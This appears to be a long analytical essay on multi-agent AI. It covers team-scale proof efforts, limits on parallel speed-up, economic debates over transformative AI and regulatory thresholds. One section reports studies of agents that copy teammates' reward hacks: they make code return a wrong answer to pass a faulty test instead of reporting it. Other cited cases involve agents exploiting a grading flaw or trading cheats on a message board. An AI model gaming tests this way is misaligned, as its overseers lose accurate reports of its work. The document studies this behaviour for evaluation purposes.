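OpenAI has not published results for one agent with the same budget, or for 10,000 agents that could not exchange messages. The model also improved during the run, and people decided where to send the agents and what to tell them. The result therefore shows what the model, the number of agents, their messages and the researchers achieved together, but not how much each contributed. The work on the easier problem suggests that the number of agents was not the only thing that mattered. That work took about 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the 880,000 available to the full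 Navier–Stokes team, and it gave that team a major part of its starting point.

A dispute over credit also affects how much we can conclude from the run about original ideas. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of Claude and Codex. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about them. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. OpenAI "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but considers this unlikely. A company that hears such a rumour can infer that p is probably not zero, and Willison raises the possibility that knowing a solution exists may be enough to prompt millions of dollars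 of spending on the same problem.

### A thousand agents on a proof that already existed

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic twice used agents in 2026 to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, with every step explicit. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, so the agents did not have to discover whether it was true.

| | September | November |
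|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | About the level of Claude Fable 5.1 | An early Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Direction | A researcher | One lead agent |
| Shared record of the work | Prove2Me, a platform built for this purpose | A general database and Git, a system for sharing code |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output | About 6 billion tokens | A third as many |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | A seventh as long |

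The agents' first attempts, before September, had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Prove2Me solved this with a shared graph that linked every statement to the smaller statements it depended on. An agent could use the graph to find a statement that was ready to work on, then prove it in a separate file without changing the others.

In November Anthropic replaced the platform with ordinary tools. The lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. Anthropic also gave them a head start with a list of 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it), a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 smaller results that the September team had already proved.

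The November run was about nine times as fast because it produced a third as many tokens at about three times the rate. Extra agents can explain the faster rate, but not why the team needed so many fewer tokens, which may be due to the better model, the head start or both.

The rate rose much less than the number of agents. If the September team had 50 members, the November team was 20 times as large but wrote only three times as fast, so each agent wrote less than a sixth as much per hour. Some may have been waiting for a result from another agent, or for Lean to finish checking a file.

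Waiting limits every project that people or agents divide. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and N agents split the rest perfectly, the greatest possible speed-up is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. When 5% of the work is sequential, 1,000 agents are at most about 20 times as fast as one, and a million agents are hardly any faster than that. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, says that its system can use up to 100 agents at once and finishes work 4.5 times as fast as an agent that does one thing at a time. If all 100 were running, a gain of that size is what Amdahl's law gives when about a fifth of the work is sequential.

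### When sharing results matters more than numbers

The Fermat agents were working from a known proof and had a list of milestones, so they mostly had to finish a very large number of pieces and fit them together. A team looking for a new proof doesn't know what the pieces are. If the proof needs an idea that the model will never produce, adding more copies of the model won't help.

Many discoveries need several ideas in succession, though, and then sharing results can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a proof needs five ideas, and an agent has a 1% chance of finding each one. An agent that has to find all five in one attempt succeeds about once in 10 billion tries. If the team can recognise each idea as soon as one agent finds it and pass it to the others, it needs about 100 attempts for each idea, or 500 in all.

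OpenAI did something similar when it gave the Navier–Stokes agents the solution to the easier fluid problem and passed insights between groups. But partial progress is much harder to check than a finished proof. Lean can confirm that an intermediate result is true, but someone still has to judge whether it helps solve the problem. If a team adopts a promising but mistaken idea, all its members can end up working on it at once.

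Cutting the number of attempts from 10 billion to 500 doesn't require many agents either. One agent that wrote down each idea and built on it would also need about 500 attempts, but would take longer. Several agents add ability as well as speed when they see different evidence, make different kinds of mistake, or work on something that involves more text than one model can consider at once.

### Naam's case for steep diminishing returns

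*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), distinguishes speed, meaning how fast agents solve a problem, from intelligence, meaning how hard a problem they can solve. Naam argues that more agents increase speed a good deal, but that their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He thinks the measurements count against the idea that a company could multiply its research staff by running more copies of a model, which writers who expect AI to improve itself rapidly often assume.

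He compares curves from experiments with the curves that forecasters assume. The measured gains are already much lower than the assumed ones at 100 agents, and when he extends both curves to a billion agents, they differ by orders of magnitude. For example, AI Futures Project's square-root rule for extra coders has diminishing returns but no ceiling, so a billion coders would give a speed-up of more than 30,000 times. If the true curve levels off after a few hundred agents, the remaining copies add almost nothing.

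He also cites figures from an earlier post on AI research. OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. The comparison is rough, because agents do more than start experiments, and experiments need chips that may be in short supply. But a chip shortage would support his wider point, since additional agents would mostly wait for the same machines.

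Naam concludes that even billions of copies of today's models are unlikely to keep making breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless agents become much better at working in parallel. He acknowledges that he has less experimental data than he would like, and says he will adjust his view as more arrives.

The arithmetic of repeated attempts is one reason to expect the shape he describes. If a model faces ten problems and its chance per attempt is one in ten on the first, one in a hundred on the second, one in a thousand on the third and so on, each tenfold increase in attempts brings roughly one more problem within reach. The first ten attempts therefore add about as much as going from a million attempts to ten million. The gains stop if the model has no chance on the later problems.

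But the curve can flatten on a benchmark that counts solved problems even when the last few solutions are valuable. If the next problem is Navier–Stokes, a company may gladly pay for ten times as many agents to get that one extra solution.

A more direct reply is that the experiments tested agents with little practice at teamwork. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* expects developers to train agents to cooperate. It concedes that large gains require tasks whose parts don't need much shared context, though agents can still exchange information occasionally. Nobody knows what fraction of tasks are like this, but its view is that most economically relevant ones are. Claude Mythos 5's 85% in the test with scattered evidence shows how much a different model can improve a team's score. If training keeps raising such scores, curves based on older agents will underestimate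 later ones.

This reply is stronger for office work than for breakthroughs. Training can reduce the losses from bad coordination, which would bring a team closer to a single agent that knew everything its members knew. That doesn't mean the team would have ideas that the single agent couldn't. Naam accepts that better methods of parallel work could change his conclusion, but he suspects the limit may lie in the structure of the research problems.

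Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* puts this disagreement into a model of self-improving AI. In the usual model, the outcome depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how strongly progress responds to more research effort. Epoch AI adds a third factor, how quickly new technology raises the limit on parallel work. Naam's evidence is mainly about the current limit, while the reply to him is about how fast it will rise.

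Noah Smith, the economics writer who republished Naam's essay, wonders in his introduction how much the question matters while the underlying models keep improving steadily. His doubt is fair for a forecast of AI progress as a whole. It doesn't help assess the critics' claim that architecture may matter as much as depth, because testing that claim requires measuring what the arrangement of agents adds when the model stays the same.

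### A comparison at equal compute

Such a measurement would start with problems that have reliable checks and that the model rarely solves in one attempt. The researchers would fix a total budget and compare four ways of spending it:

- One agent works for a long time and keeps its own notes.
- Many agents work separately, and a checker picks out any correct answer.
- Many agents divide the work and share their results.
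- A stronger model works alone and spends the same amount of money.

If the agents that share results solve no more problems than the separate agents, the team has added nothing beyond repeated attempts. If they solve more, but the single agent with notes solves just as many, the team has added speed. If the team beats both, it has added ability, at least on those problems. Comparing the team with the stronger model shows whether the money would have been better spent on depth. Repeating the comparison with 10, 100 and 1,000 times the budget would test whether the gains level off as Naam expects.

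The budget has to include reading as well as writing. OpenAI and Anthropic reported only output tokens for their large runs, but agents that communicate also read one another's messages. If each of 1,000 agents wrote one 500-token message and all the others read it, they would write half a million tokens and read about 500 million. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $40 per million output tokens and $8 per million input tokens. At those prices, the writing would cost $20 and the reading about $4,000.

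Anthropic's 60 statements would be a convenient set of problems, because Lean can check each of them. The November run's output of about 2 billion tokens would cost about $80,000 at those prices, so researchers could afford to repeat it. A single agent would need more than three years to do the same amount of work at the same pace, which is too long to wait, so that part of the comparison has to be smaller, such as ten agents for one day against one agent for ten days.

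A team of agents that communicate can be compared at full size with a team of agents that work separately, because both would finish in about a day. Each team would have 1,000 agents, but only one would have the shared database. For each team, a grader would count the statements that at least one agent proved. The output of the two runs would cost about $160,000 in total if each run used as many tokens as the November team.

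## Does a level of ability predict how much AI changes the world?

Comparing a team of agents with a single agent at equal compute would show whether the team can prove more, but not how its work would affect anyone outside the laboratory. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by its consequences, as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) points out that some writers have since used the term for changes on the scale of electricity. Open Philanthropy later published a note stressing that it meant an extremely large change. The approach has a precedent from 1965, when Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, discussed in purely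 economic terms machines that could fill any human role in an organisation, according to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI deliberately leaves out ability. One of his examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments. Another greatly reduces the labour needed to interpret surveillance data. Each would have to beat people in only a few areas, so it could be transformative without being AGI. Conversely, a system that matched people at every cognitive task would change little if it cost more than a person's salary, if the law kept it out of hospitals and courts, or if no company reorganised its work to use it.

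Because the broad definition leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed one. AI meets it in any of three ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- It could do the work that made up most full-time jobs, or earned more than half of all wages, in 2016, at about the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as advanced autonomous weapons might be.

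The detailed definition again relies partly on ability, since two of its three conditions describe what AI could do, and one of those also sets a price. Karnofsky thought that a system that met this definition would "quite likely" meet the broad one. People who doubt that ability predicts how much AI changes the world question whether this is so likely.

### How well agents work together

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) gives one reason to doubt that a level of ability predicts how much AI changes the world. It keeps Legg's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, but points out that the competitors in an economy are firms. Alex Imas, who like Andrew Koh is an economist at Google DeepMind, calls the solo agent "the wrong economic object".

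Imas and colleagues describe an example economy with six coders, six writers and two coordinators. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, a writer has the opposite scores, and a coordinator scores 1 at both. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average coding score and average writing score, so a low average in either skill pulls it down. A coder or a writer alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. Together they average 5 at each skill, so their competence is 5. An AI that scored 3 at both skills would beat each of the 14 people individually, but a firm of its copies would lose to a firm of coders and writers unless the copies coordinated much better. Imas and colleagues call the human advantage mosaic intelligence. Copies of one model lack it because they all have the same strengths and weaknesses.

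Coordination has its own score, c. In a firm with m workers and a competence of L, output per worker is

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term combines what workers gain from one another's output with what they lose by splitting their attention among more colleagues. If c is below 1, the losses eventually outweigh the gains, and output per worker peaks at a firm size of 1.75/(1 − c) − 1. That size does not depend on competence, so more competent agents make a firm more productive without making it larger.

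For copies of an AI with a competence of 1, the formulas give these values:

| Coordination score | Best firm size | Output per copy at that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 (the human average) | 7 | 2.9 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 | 3.9 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| 1.00 | No limit | Approaches 5.8 |

Once c passes 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one, and a single firm takes over any market with enough demand. Imas and colleagues think AI could pass this threshold because AI copies can hand over their complete working state and have no careers to pursue. Human workers, by contrast, lose details when they pass work on, and their interests diverge as a firm grows.

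The effects on people depend on whether AI improves in competence or coordination, so a model's scores on individual tasks are not enough to predict them. When AI matches the average person at both, all 14 people keep their jobs, but the specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 because the AI copies add output and push down its price. If AI then becomes more competent than anyone but coordinates no better, its firms stay at about seven copies, and coordinators, who had the lowest task scores, now earn more than specialists (0.48 against 0.39). If coordination improves instead, some coordinators lose their jobs because the copies can coordinate without them.

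However, one firm could take over an industry long before the industry produced much more. In the table, as coordination rises from 0.78 to 1, the best firm size goes from seven to infinity, but output per copy only doubles, and doubling competence would have the same effect. Gains are also slow just past the threshold. With a score of 1.04, a large firm would have to become about 34 million times larger to double its output per copy again, compared with four times larger at a score of 1.5. Imas and colleagues admit that this formula is a little ad hoc, and they build their general model on looser assumptions.

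Sudden job losses don't require AI to reach the threshold either. In one simulation, all twelve specialists lose their jobs when AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85, because AI-only firms then become cheaper than human ones. Cheaper computing could also bring the costs of AI-only firms below those of human ones.

Nobody has measured c for real AI systems. Imas and colleagues infer from the poor record of agent teams that it is below 1. They also cite the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who credits coordination between agents with less than 10% of recent breakthroughs. Imas and colleagues think a value of c below 1 helps explain why the economy has changed so little while test scores have risen so fast.

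### How quickly organisations change

Firms in that model reorganize instantly, because it compares one settled state of the economy with another. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think reorganizing is the slow part. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean small.

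The essay *AI as Normal Technology* divides the process by which AI changes the world into stages. Inventors develop a method, others turn it into products, people and companies decide to use the products, and then work and society adapt. In slides with the same title, Narayanan uses software as an example. Language models are the method, an AI code editor is a product, and people who make simple apps with it are early adopters. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a test of a model measures only the first stage.

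One of those limits is the need to learn on the job. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan says that AI systems can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to do so while doing real tasks inside real organisations. The agent that prepares a company's quarterly report, for example, may come across a client paying in shares only once a year, and working faster won't make that case come up sooner.

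*AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, argues that no level of capability will have sudden effects, and that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and policymakers nothing to act on. Imas and colleagues disagree, since their model allows abrupt changes in employment and market structure. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can predict AI's social effects from the technology itself. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that the spread of AI companions surprised most observers, and that the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened by September 2025.

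Their position has developed since then. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that organisations will determine how fast change happens. In their example, a new drug takes four years to discover and six to test, so it would still take six years if AI made discovery instantaneous. They want researchers to ask whether computer simulation and reformed regulators could shorten those six years. They are therefore arguing more that the speed of change depends on decisions outside the AI companies than that change must be slow.

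### The same ability at a lower price

AI could also become transformative without getting any more capable. The improvements in hardware and algorithms that Genewein and colleagues estimate would together cut the cost of a fixed amount of AI work by a factor of 4.5 each year, which they round down to 4. A workload that costs $1 billion today would then become affordable to almost anyone within a decade:

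| Years from now | Cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion |
| 2 | $62.5 million |
| 4 | $3.9 million |
| 6 | $244,000 |
| 8 | $15,000 |
| 10 | $954 |

The system has the same ability in every row. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run would have cost about $6.5 million at public prices. At this rate, the same run would cost about $6 in ten years. Genewein and colleagues call the general result "cognitive industrialization", by analogy with mechanised manufacturing.

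Price matters just as much in the economy of coders and writers, where one AI copy costs 1 unit to run. An AI with average human competence and coordination produces about 5 units of output per copy, compared with 13.8 per person in the best teams of specialists. If people and copies cost the same at first, the human teams produce much more for the same money. But if the price of a copy fell fourfold each year, AI would match them on output for the same money in about nine months, without any gain in ability.

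The forecast depends on both hardware and algorithms continuing to improve. If algorithms stopped improving, hardware that got 1.5 times better for its price each year would still leave the $1 billion workload costing about $17 million after ten years. So far, the prices that developers charge for a given benchmark score have fallen 5- to 13-fold a year, faster than the forecast's fourfold, partly because of competition. Genewein and colleagues add that some useful work may always need the newest and largest models. In cybersecurity, for example, cheaper AI helps attackers as well as defenders, so an older model may no longer be good enough.

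A lower price also helps only where price was the obstacle. Once someone has proved a theorem, a second proof for $6 is worth very little, and cheaper reasoning will not give a hospital the patients it lacks for a trial.

Some people who rank AI by ability include cost in their definitions. Karnofsky's detailed definition compares the cost of AI with the cost of employing people, and AI Futures Project's definition of an automated coder limits how much of a company's computing power the coder may use. An unchanged model could therefore rise to a higher level because chips got cheaper.

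### The case that enough ability removes the obstacles

People work on the problems of teamwork, reorganisation and high costs, and a sufficiently able AI could work on them too. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) says the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do, including managing other AIs. If it lacks a skill, developers can pay people to record themselves using that skill and train the next model on the recordings. In the *Asterisk* debate, Cotra asks whether better models will transfer what they learn where data is plentiful to jobs where it is scarce. An agent that could do this would need less practice inside each company.

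Imas and colleagues give another argument for rapid change. Earlier machines had to operate within human firms, whereas AI agents could form their own. These new firms would have no old habits to break and could replace competitors that never learned to use AI, so an industry might reorganise quickly even if its existing companies could not.

The most far-reaching version concerns AI research itself. If AI speeds up the work that produces better AI, the rate of growth can rise as the technology improves, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. Suppose AI's capacity doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. Any number of doublings would fit into 24 months, while steady growth at the original rate would produce only two. Genewein and colleagues expect physical and economic limits to end this kind of growth, but nobody knows at what level. If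 those limits were very high, whether AI can do AI research unaided would predict most of what followed.

This case is persuasive for obstacles that consist of cognitive work. It is weaker where someone has to give permission, because an AI that could design a better drug trial would still need a regulator to approve it and patients to enrol. It is also weaker where the work is physical. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports estimates by Ben Jones and co-authors that if AI took over all research work that does not require physical activity, output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology. Amdahl's law gives these ceilings if physical work makes up about 7% of research in computer science and statistics and 25% to 33% in chemistry and biology. Greater cognitive ability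 would not raise them unless it also produced better robots or reduced the need for experiments.

theahura considers it almost tautological that no jobs would remain if AI could do everything better than people. In the model of coders and writers, however, specialists keep their jobs even when AI beats them at every skill, because their wages fall far enough to make them worth hiring. Imas and colleagues examined only AI just above that level, so their result doesn't settle what would happen as it improved further.

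### What the economy shows so far

In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. He found that the boom had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.6% when he included the rise in share prices. Spending on data centres had grown by 1.3% of GDP relative to its earlier trend, but about three quarters of that went on imports, which do not add to US output.

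Those figures measure the effect of spending on AI, so they are almost no evidence of what AI can do for its users. Furman left productivity gains out of the simulation and called the signs of them "debatable and not large". In July, he told Feng Difan of the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AI might have added about half a percentage point to US productivity since 2019. Productivity grew by roughly 14% over that period. Feng's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026) also reports that Furman expects productivity to grow by about 2.5% a year in future, up from 1.5% but below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

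Furman divided companies into three groups. Some are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use AI, most have not yet used it on a large scale, and perhaps 10% have made large gains. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. AI's effects on jobs and productivity still looked small.

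This pattern gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, because companies can buy the same models but get very different results. However, the successful 10% might simply do work that suits AI, and Furman's figure is a rough estimate. Poor coordination between agents could also explain small effects, but it can't be the main reason in companies that hardly use AI.

In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) judges that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the Council's staff of 35 did when he ran it. If he is right, today's models could already replace most of the staff in one skilled office, yet their effect on the whole economy remains hard to detect. Those who emphasise ability can answer that the best models are too new to appear in the data. Carollo and colleagues completed most of their analysis in June, three months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.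 This is a fair point about the newest models, but it implies that effects take time to follow ability.

### What research shows so far

AI has changed some kinds of research much faster than it has changed the economy. Besides the Navier–Stokes proof, Genewein and colleagues list a 500,000-line program that AI translated into another programming language in under two weeks, and nearly a thousand security flaws that it found in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for. A computer can do much of the checking in each case.

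Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between such work and open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. Self-improvement probably needs both kinds of work, since someone has to choose which experiments are worth running. But Kapoor and colleagues tested only one set of agents, and they plan to repeat the test as models and harnesses improve.

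Research speed can also be measured by progress per dollar. EconoTimes describes a chart, posted by Seb Krier, of progress on an index that METR tracks. Each $1 billion of AI spending bought 6.58 points in 2024 but 0.76 in the third quarter of 2026, so by this measure progress has become almost nine times as expensive. It isn't necessarily getting slower, because total spending may have risen more than ninefold, and a point near the top of an index may represent a larger advance than one near the bottom.

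### Observations that would favour each side

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describes how AI could affect the economy by 2030. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual GDP growth. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15% a year, fast enough to double in five years. If growth like that soon followed the arrival of much more capable models, it would be strong evidence for the people who emphasise ability. If models matched experts at nearly everything but growth stayed in the modest range for years, the evidence would favour Narayanan and Kapoor.

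Other observations could separate the explanations sooner:

| Observation | What it would suggest matters most |
|---|---|
| An unchanged model keeps raising productivity for years after its release | Adoption and institutions |
| Use of an old model spreads widely as soon as its price falls | Cost |
| AI-run firms become much larger after agents improve at teamwork but not at individual tasks | Coordination |
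| Each generation of models affects the economy sooner than the last, even in medicine and law | Ability |
| Reviewers accept agents' open-ended AI research, and models then improve faster for the same spending | Ability, through self-improvement |

Imas expects wages to change before employment or market structure does. Falling pay in occupations that keep their workers would fit that prediction, but an ordinary surplus of workers could also lower pay.

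Without waiting for national statistics, researchers could follow several hundred companies that start using the same model in the same month, and note which ones change people's jobs, approval procedures and records. If only the companies that reorganised became more productive, the model's ability would be a poor predictor of its effects. If the next, more capable model then brought the other companies the same gains without reorganisation, greater ability would have removed the need to reorganise.

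## Can tests of single models show what groups of them will do?

Researchers can collect company data for years to learn what reorganisation adds to a model. Regulators and safety teams have less time, because they want to find dangerous abilities before anyone can use them. Many of their tests and thresholds apply to single models. If a group of agents can do things its members can't, or behaves in ways they don't, a model could pass all its tests and still contribute to serious harm.

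### What the thresholds count

The European Union's AI Act puts extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which shows the text as of 27 July 2026, after that year's amendments.

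Running ten thousand copies of a model or giving it a better harness adds nothing to that total. Suppose five companies each train a model with 6 × 10^24 operations, and agents built on all five work together. The models' combined training compute is three times the threshold, but the presumption applies to none of them. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The word "impact" may allow the Commission to consider what a model does in groups, but the classification would still apply to the individual model.

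The Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Act's threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would soon pass it. The Commission had not committed to updating it. Raising the threshold would keep the rule focused on the most advanced models, but would also exempt more of the cheaper models that a network of agents might combine.

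Company policies can instead define a threshold by the effect AI has. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, last updated in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In 2025, this threshold included the ability to fully automate entry-level research work, which describes what a model can do. Since April 2026, it has been a doubling of the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, enough to fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. This threshold covers groups, because a thousand coordinated agents could cause that doubling as readily as one very capable model.

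It is hard to know in advance whether a new model will push a company past such a threshold. In February 2026, under the earlier definition, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Anthropic's choices also matter to other companies, because such policies have served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI.

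### Agents that cheat after seeing others cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents behave differently once they can see one another's work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, and recorded the designs and predictions in advance. About 80% of the agents ran on a single model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made its program return the wrong answer that the test required, instead of honestly failing the test or reporting the fault. In teams, agents could also open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, most of which an automatic check had labelled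 "accepted" or "rejected".

These results, all for gpt-5.6-luna, come from several of the experiments:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| A cheating neighbour in a network of 256 agents | 44% |
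| No cheating neighbour in such a network | 2% |

The contrast between 94% and 4% comes from live teams, where cheats may have appeared mostly on problems that made cheating easy. In a fairer comparison, Vaid controlled what the file contained, and one accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%. The effect is still large, but the starting rate was already far above 7%.

One sentence in the agents' instructions explains much of the higher starting rate. When Vaid told lone agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, even though their file was empty. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated. So a test of one agent would reveal some of what looks like a group effect, if the tester used the same instructions as the real system.

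In the networks, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, without labels, and Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents gave warnings, they kept the share to 12%. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so it would be risky to conclude that Claude models in general resist bad examples.

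Rare behaviour also matters more in a large group. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of starting to cheat, a tester who runs 50 agents separately will probably see no cheating. In a group of 256, there is a 92% chance that at least one agent starts, and the others may then copy it.

### Why cheating is not evidence of greater ability

Vaid's experiments show that a group can change what its members are willing to do, but not that it can solve harder problems. Agents could pass the faulty test only by cheating, and some found the cheat alone, so the groups did nothing that was beyond their members. An accepted cheat gave other agents a working method as well as apparent permission, but most could probably have worked out on their own how to return one expected number.

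However, cheating can make a group look more able than it is. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a flaw in the grading system, and others learned the trick from a shared library of accepted proofs. Judged by its score alone, the group soon appeared to have solved all 34 of its remaining problems.

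Incidents outside controlled experiments are harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that used a message board to share ways to cheat. The agents that found the board had probably been looking for ways to cheat already, so it is unclear how strongly the behaviour spread. Vaid avoided this problem by choosing what each agent saw.

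### Recognising ability that only the group has

A test for patchwork AGI has to measure what a network of agents can do rather than how it behaves. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for a network that routinely solves tasks that none of its agents can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. They don't say how many kinds would be enough. An evaluator could borrow the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' psychometric score, though that list was designed for a single mind.

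Suppose agent A can value contracts and agent B can read German:

| Task | A alone | B alone | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value a contract written in English | Yes | No | Yes |
| Translate a German lease | No | Yes | Yes |
| Value a contract that depends on a German lease | No | No | Yes |

Only the last task meets the criterion, but the first two already make the pair more general than either member. A collection of specialists like Drexler's could cover every human task, yet none of those tasks would meet the criterion, because some member could do each one alone. Evaluators should therefore also measure the range of tasks the whole network covers.

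For a fair comparison with the group, the evaluator should give each agent the group's tools and computing budget before testing what it can do alone.

There are too many possible teams to test them all. Ten agents can form 1,023 groups, counting single agents, and twenty can form more than a million. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the groups that actually form. Evaluators would record the hardest tasks that the best groups complete and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. They would also look for agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information, which might be the beginnings of a stable "intelligence core". Such a core can be hard to follow because agents can copy themselves, create helpers or disappear. If general ability builds up gradually, it may not arrive on any particular day, so the trend would matter more than any threshold.

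### Better coordination among unchanged agents

*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) argues mathematically that a group can change abruptly while every agent in it stays the same. The theory is about work where agents gain by doing different things, such as one writing code and another reviewing it.

In the paper's game, two agents each choose to go or to defer. Each loses 1 point if both go and gets 3 if both defer. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2. Agents that choose independently, each going half the time, average 2.5 points, while agents that always make opposite choices average 4.

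To take opposite roles, they need a signal about who should do what. In the theory, the signal comes from each agent's record of past roles, which its partners can read imperfectly. Following the signal adds to the record, which makes the next signal clearer. For one kind of role, the strength of this feedback is

Λ = (2β/γ) × η × ((1 − ρ)/σ) × u

where β is how strongly actions shape the record and γ is how fast the record fades. The agent's skill at using the signal is η, and σ is the noise in the signal. The correlation between the records of paired agents is ρ, and u is the strength of the convention that links records to roles. If Λ is below 1, small differences between agents fade. If it is above 1, they grow into lasting roles.

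Suppose Λ is 0.6 when a platform pairs agents at random, so that ρ is 0. If the platform instead pairs agents with opposite records, ρ becomes −1 and Λ doubles to 1.2, as it also would if the noise were halved. Lasting roles now appear, but a test of each agent would give the same result as before, because η, the only term that describes an agent's own ability, has not changed.

The theory also supports people who emphasise the single model. When η is very small, even the best pairing leaves Λ below 1, a limit that Puelma Touzel calls a "cognitive floor". But the floor depends on the noise and on how long records last, so a platform can lower it, and knowing an agent's ability is not enough to tell whether the agent is above the floor.

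Someone watching the platform might see the change coming, because the variation between agents' records grows in proportion to 1/(1 − Λ) as Λ approaches 1. When Λ is 0.9, the variation is ten times its base level. Detecting this requires access to the platform's records and a change slow enough to measure. In some cases many kinds of role appear at once, and the roles that have already formed give little sign that this will happen. Platform owners can spread the changes out, but they have a reason not to, because in one example doing so removed about 40% of the gain from coordination.

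All this is theory, with no data from real agents. The gain from 2.5 to 4 points comes from a simple game, and Puelma Touzel assumes, rather than shows, that general ability would emerge in the same way. The paper establishes that tests of individual agents can in principle miss such a change, but how often they do in practice is an open question.

### Protecting a network in layers

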